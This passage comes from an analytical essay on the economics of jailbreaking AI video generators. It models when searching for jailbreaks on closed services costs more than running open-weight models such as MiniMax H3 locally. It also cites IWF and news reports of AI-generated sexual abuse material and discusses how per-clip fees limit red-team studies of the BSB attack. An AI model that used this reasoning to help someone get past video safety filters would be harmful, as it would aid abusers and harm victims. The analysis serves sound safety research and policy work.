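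1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

A gap of 235 points means that voters would prefer the open model about 20% of the time.

That gap has since narrowed sharply. The Chinese company MiniMax released the weights of its H3 model on August 3. According to 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源* (2026), H3 makes clips of up to 15 seconds with sound. Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* put it seven points behind the closed leader, which implies that voters would choose H3 over the leader 49% of the time. That leaderboard uses clips made from a starting picture, so it isn't directly comparable with the June ranking. But H3 also does much better than older open models when working from text alone. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* scores it 274 points above LTX-2.3 Pro, an open model from March, so voters should prefer H3 about 83% of the time.

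Hardware is a smaller obstacle than the original model's size suggests. TongFlow, a video software project, reports that a compressed version reduces the full system from 498 GB to about 63 GB, small enough to run on one powerful graphics card. Customers can also pay MiniMax $0.80 for ten seconds of video from H3, but a hosted service can use filters and suspend accounts.

Running a model locally still takes time to learn and set up. If that costs F and each clip then costs g, local generation becomes cheaper than searching for jailbreaks after

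F/(c/p − g)

clips. Suppose the setup costs $500 in time and money, an invented figure, and each clip costs $1.56, as estimated earlier for the largest Wan 2.1 model. Local generation pays off after about 104 clips if the closed service has a success rate of 11.0%, and after 17 if it has a rate of 2.2%. Someone who wants one clip has little reason to switch, but someone who wants thousands does.

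The open model isn't always cheaper. Someone with a shared prompt that works 70% of the time would pay $1.00 per clip on the closed service, compared with $1.56 for Wan. But that prompt may stop working, and every use leaves a record with the provider.

Higher prices and better filters can push some attackers to other models without preventing the videos they want to make. These measures still protect the closed service, and they protect potential victims from people who lack the skill or patience to use another model. MiniMax acknowledges that developers can deploy and modify released weights on their own, which creates compliance problems that hosted services don't have. It limited the licence in response to legal uncertainty, but a licence won't deter someone who already intends to break the law.

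### Did abusers search for jailbreaks at all?

Much of the documented misuse in 2025 and 2026 didn't require a search. PinkNews' *Ofcom makes ‘urgent contact’ with X over Grok generated child abuse material* (2026) describes users on X making plain requests in replies to other people's photographs. The Record quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that Grok was offering a "spicy mode" with explicit sexual content. When a service accepts plain requests, p is high, and when those requests are free, c is zero. Because these cases involve weak or deliberately permissive filters, they don't show whether a high price would stop someone facing a strong filter.

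IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit material remained on the platform after the first promises to fix the problem. That material could include old images, so the report doesn't show how long the filters kept failing. In October, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still publishing updates on its investigation.

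Reports from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, give more direct evidence that offenders use open models. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that its analysts recorded 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It says that offenders quickly adopted several open-source video models released in 2025, and that this may have contributed to the rise. The totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so they aren't an estimate of how many such videos exist.

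Some offenders use powerful hardware and workflows that take months to master, and $32 in queries is a trivial cost to them. Others need almost no skill, because "nudifying" apps can now make sexual videos of anyone whose photograph is public. These apps matter most for attackers targeting a particular person, and neither a price rise nor a better face filter at Google would affect the apps.

The number of still images also kept increasing. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF counted 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures don't show how many of the images came from closed services.

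Public reports probably undercount jailbreaks. A mass trend on a public social network is easy to document, but someone who spends $20 privately searching for a jailbreak and shares one clip may leave no public trace. The clip itself often doesn't show which model made it or how many attempts it took. Although the reports are good evidence that many abusers have easier options than searching for jailbreaks, they are weak evidence that few abusers do so.

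### Outside testers pay the same prices

Price can be a bigger obstacle to researchers than to attackers. An attacker can stop after one success, but a researcher has to test hundreds of intents, including the ones that fail, to measure a success rate.

Peng and colleagues tested BSB on four services but tested its separate parts only on Veo 3.1, "due to the high cost of repeated video generation". The tests on Veo covered three reduced versions of the attack, whose averages add up to 11.56 video queries per intent. If they used all 700 prompts and the averages include failures, this took about 8,100 queries, or $5,700 at $0.70 each. Repeating the tests on the other three services would have added about $17,000. Without those tests, it is unclear whether the video checks save as many queries on Kling or Seedance as on Veo.

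High prices also keep samples small. With 50 prompts per category, a measured success rate of 24% has a standard error of about six percentage points. Halving that error requires four times as many prompts, which would raise the cost of testing BSB on one service from about $1,200 to $4,800, excluding tests of any competing attack.

*TempQ-Jail* avoided per-clip fees by testing an open model offline, but this left its ranking method untested on the expensive services it was designed for.

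Providers could reduce this burden by giving vetted researchers free or discounted queries and protecting their accounts from automatic suspension. In testing for child sexual abuse material, the law is a bigger obstacle than price, because a successful test would produce illegal images. The IWF reports that the British government plans to let designated authorities test whether models can produce such images. Companies would still have no legal duty to run these tests before release or to share the results.
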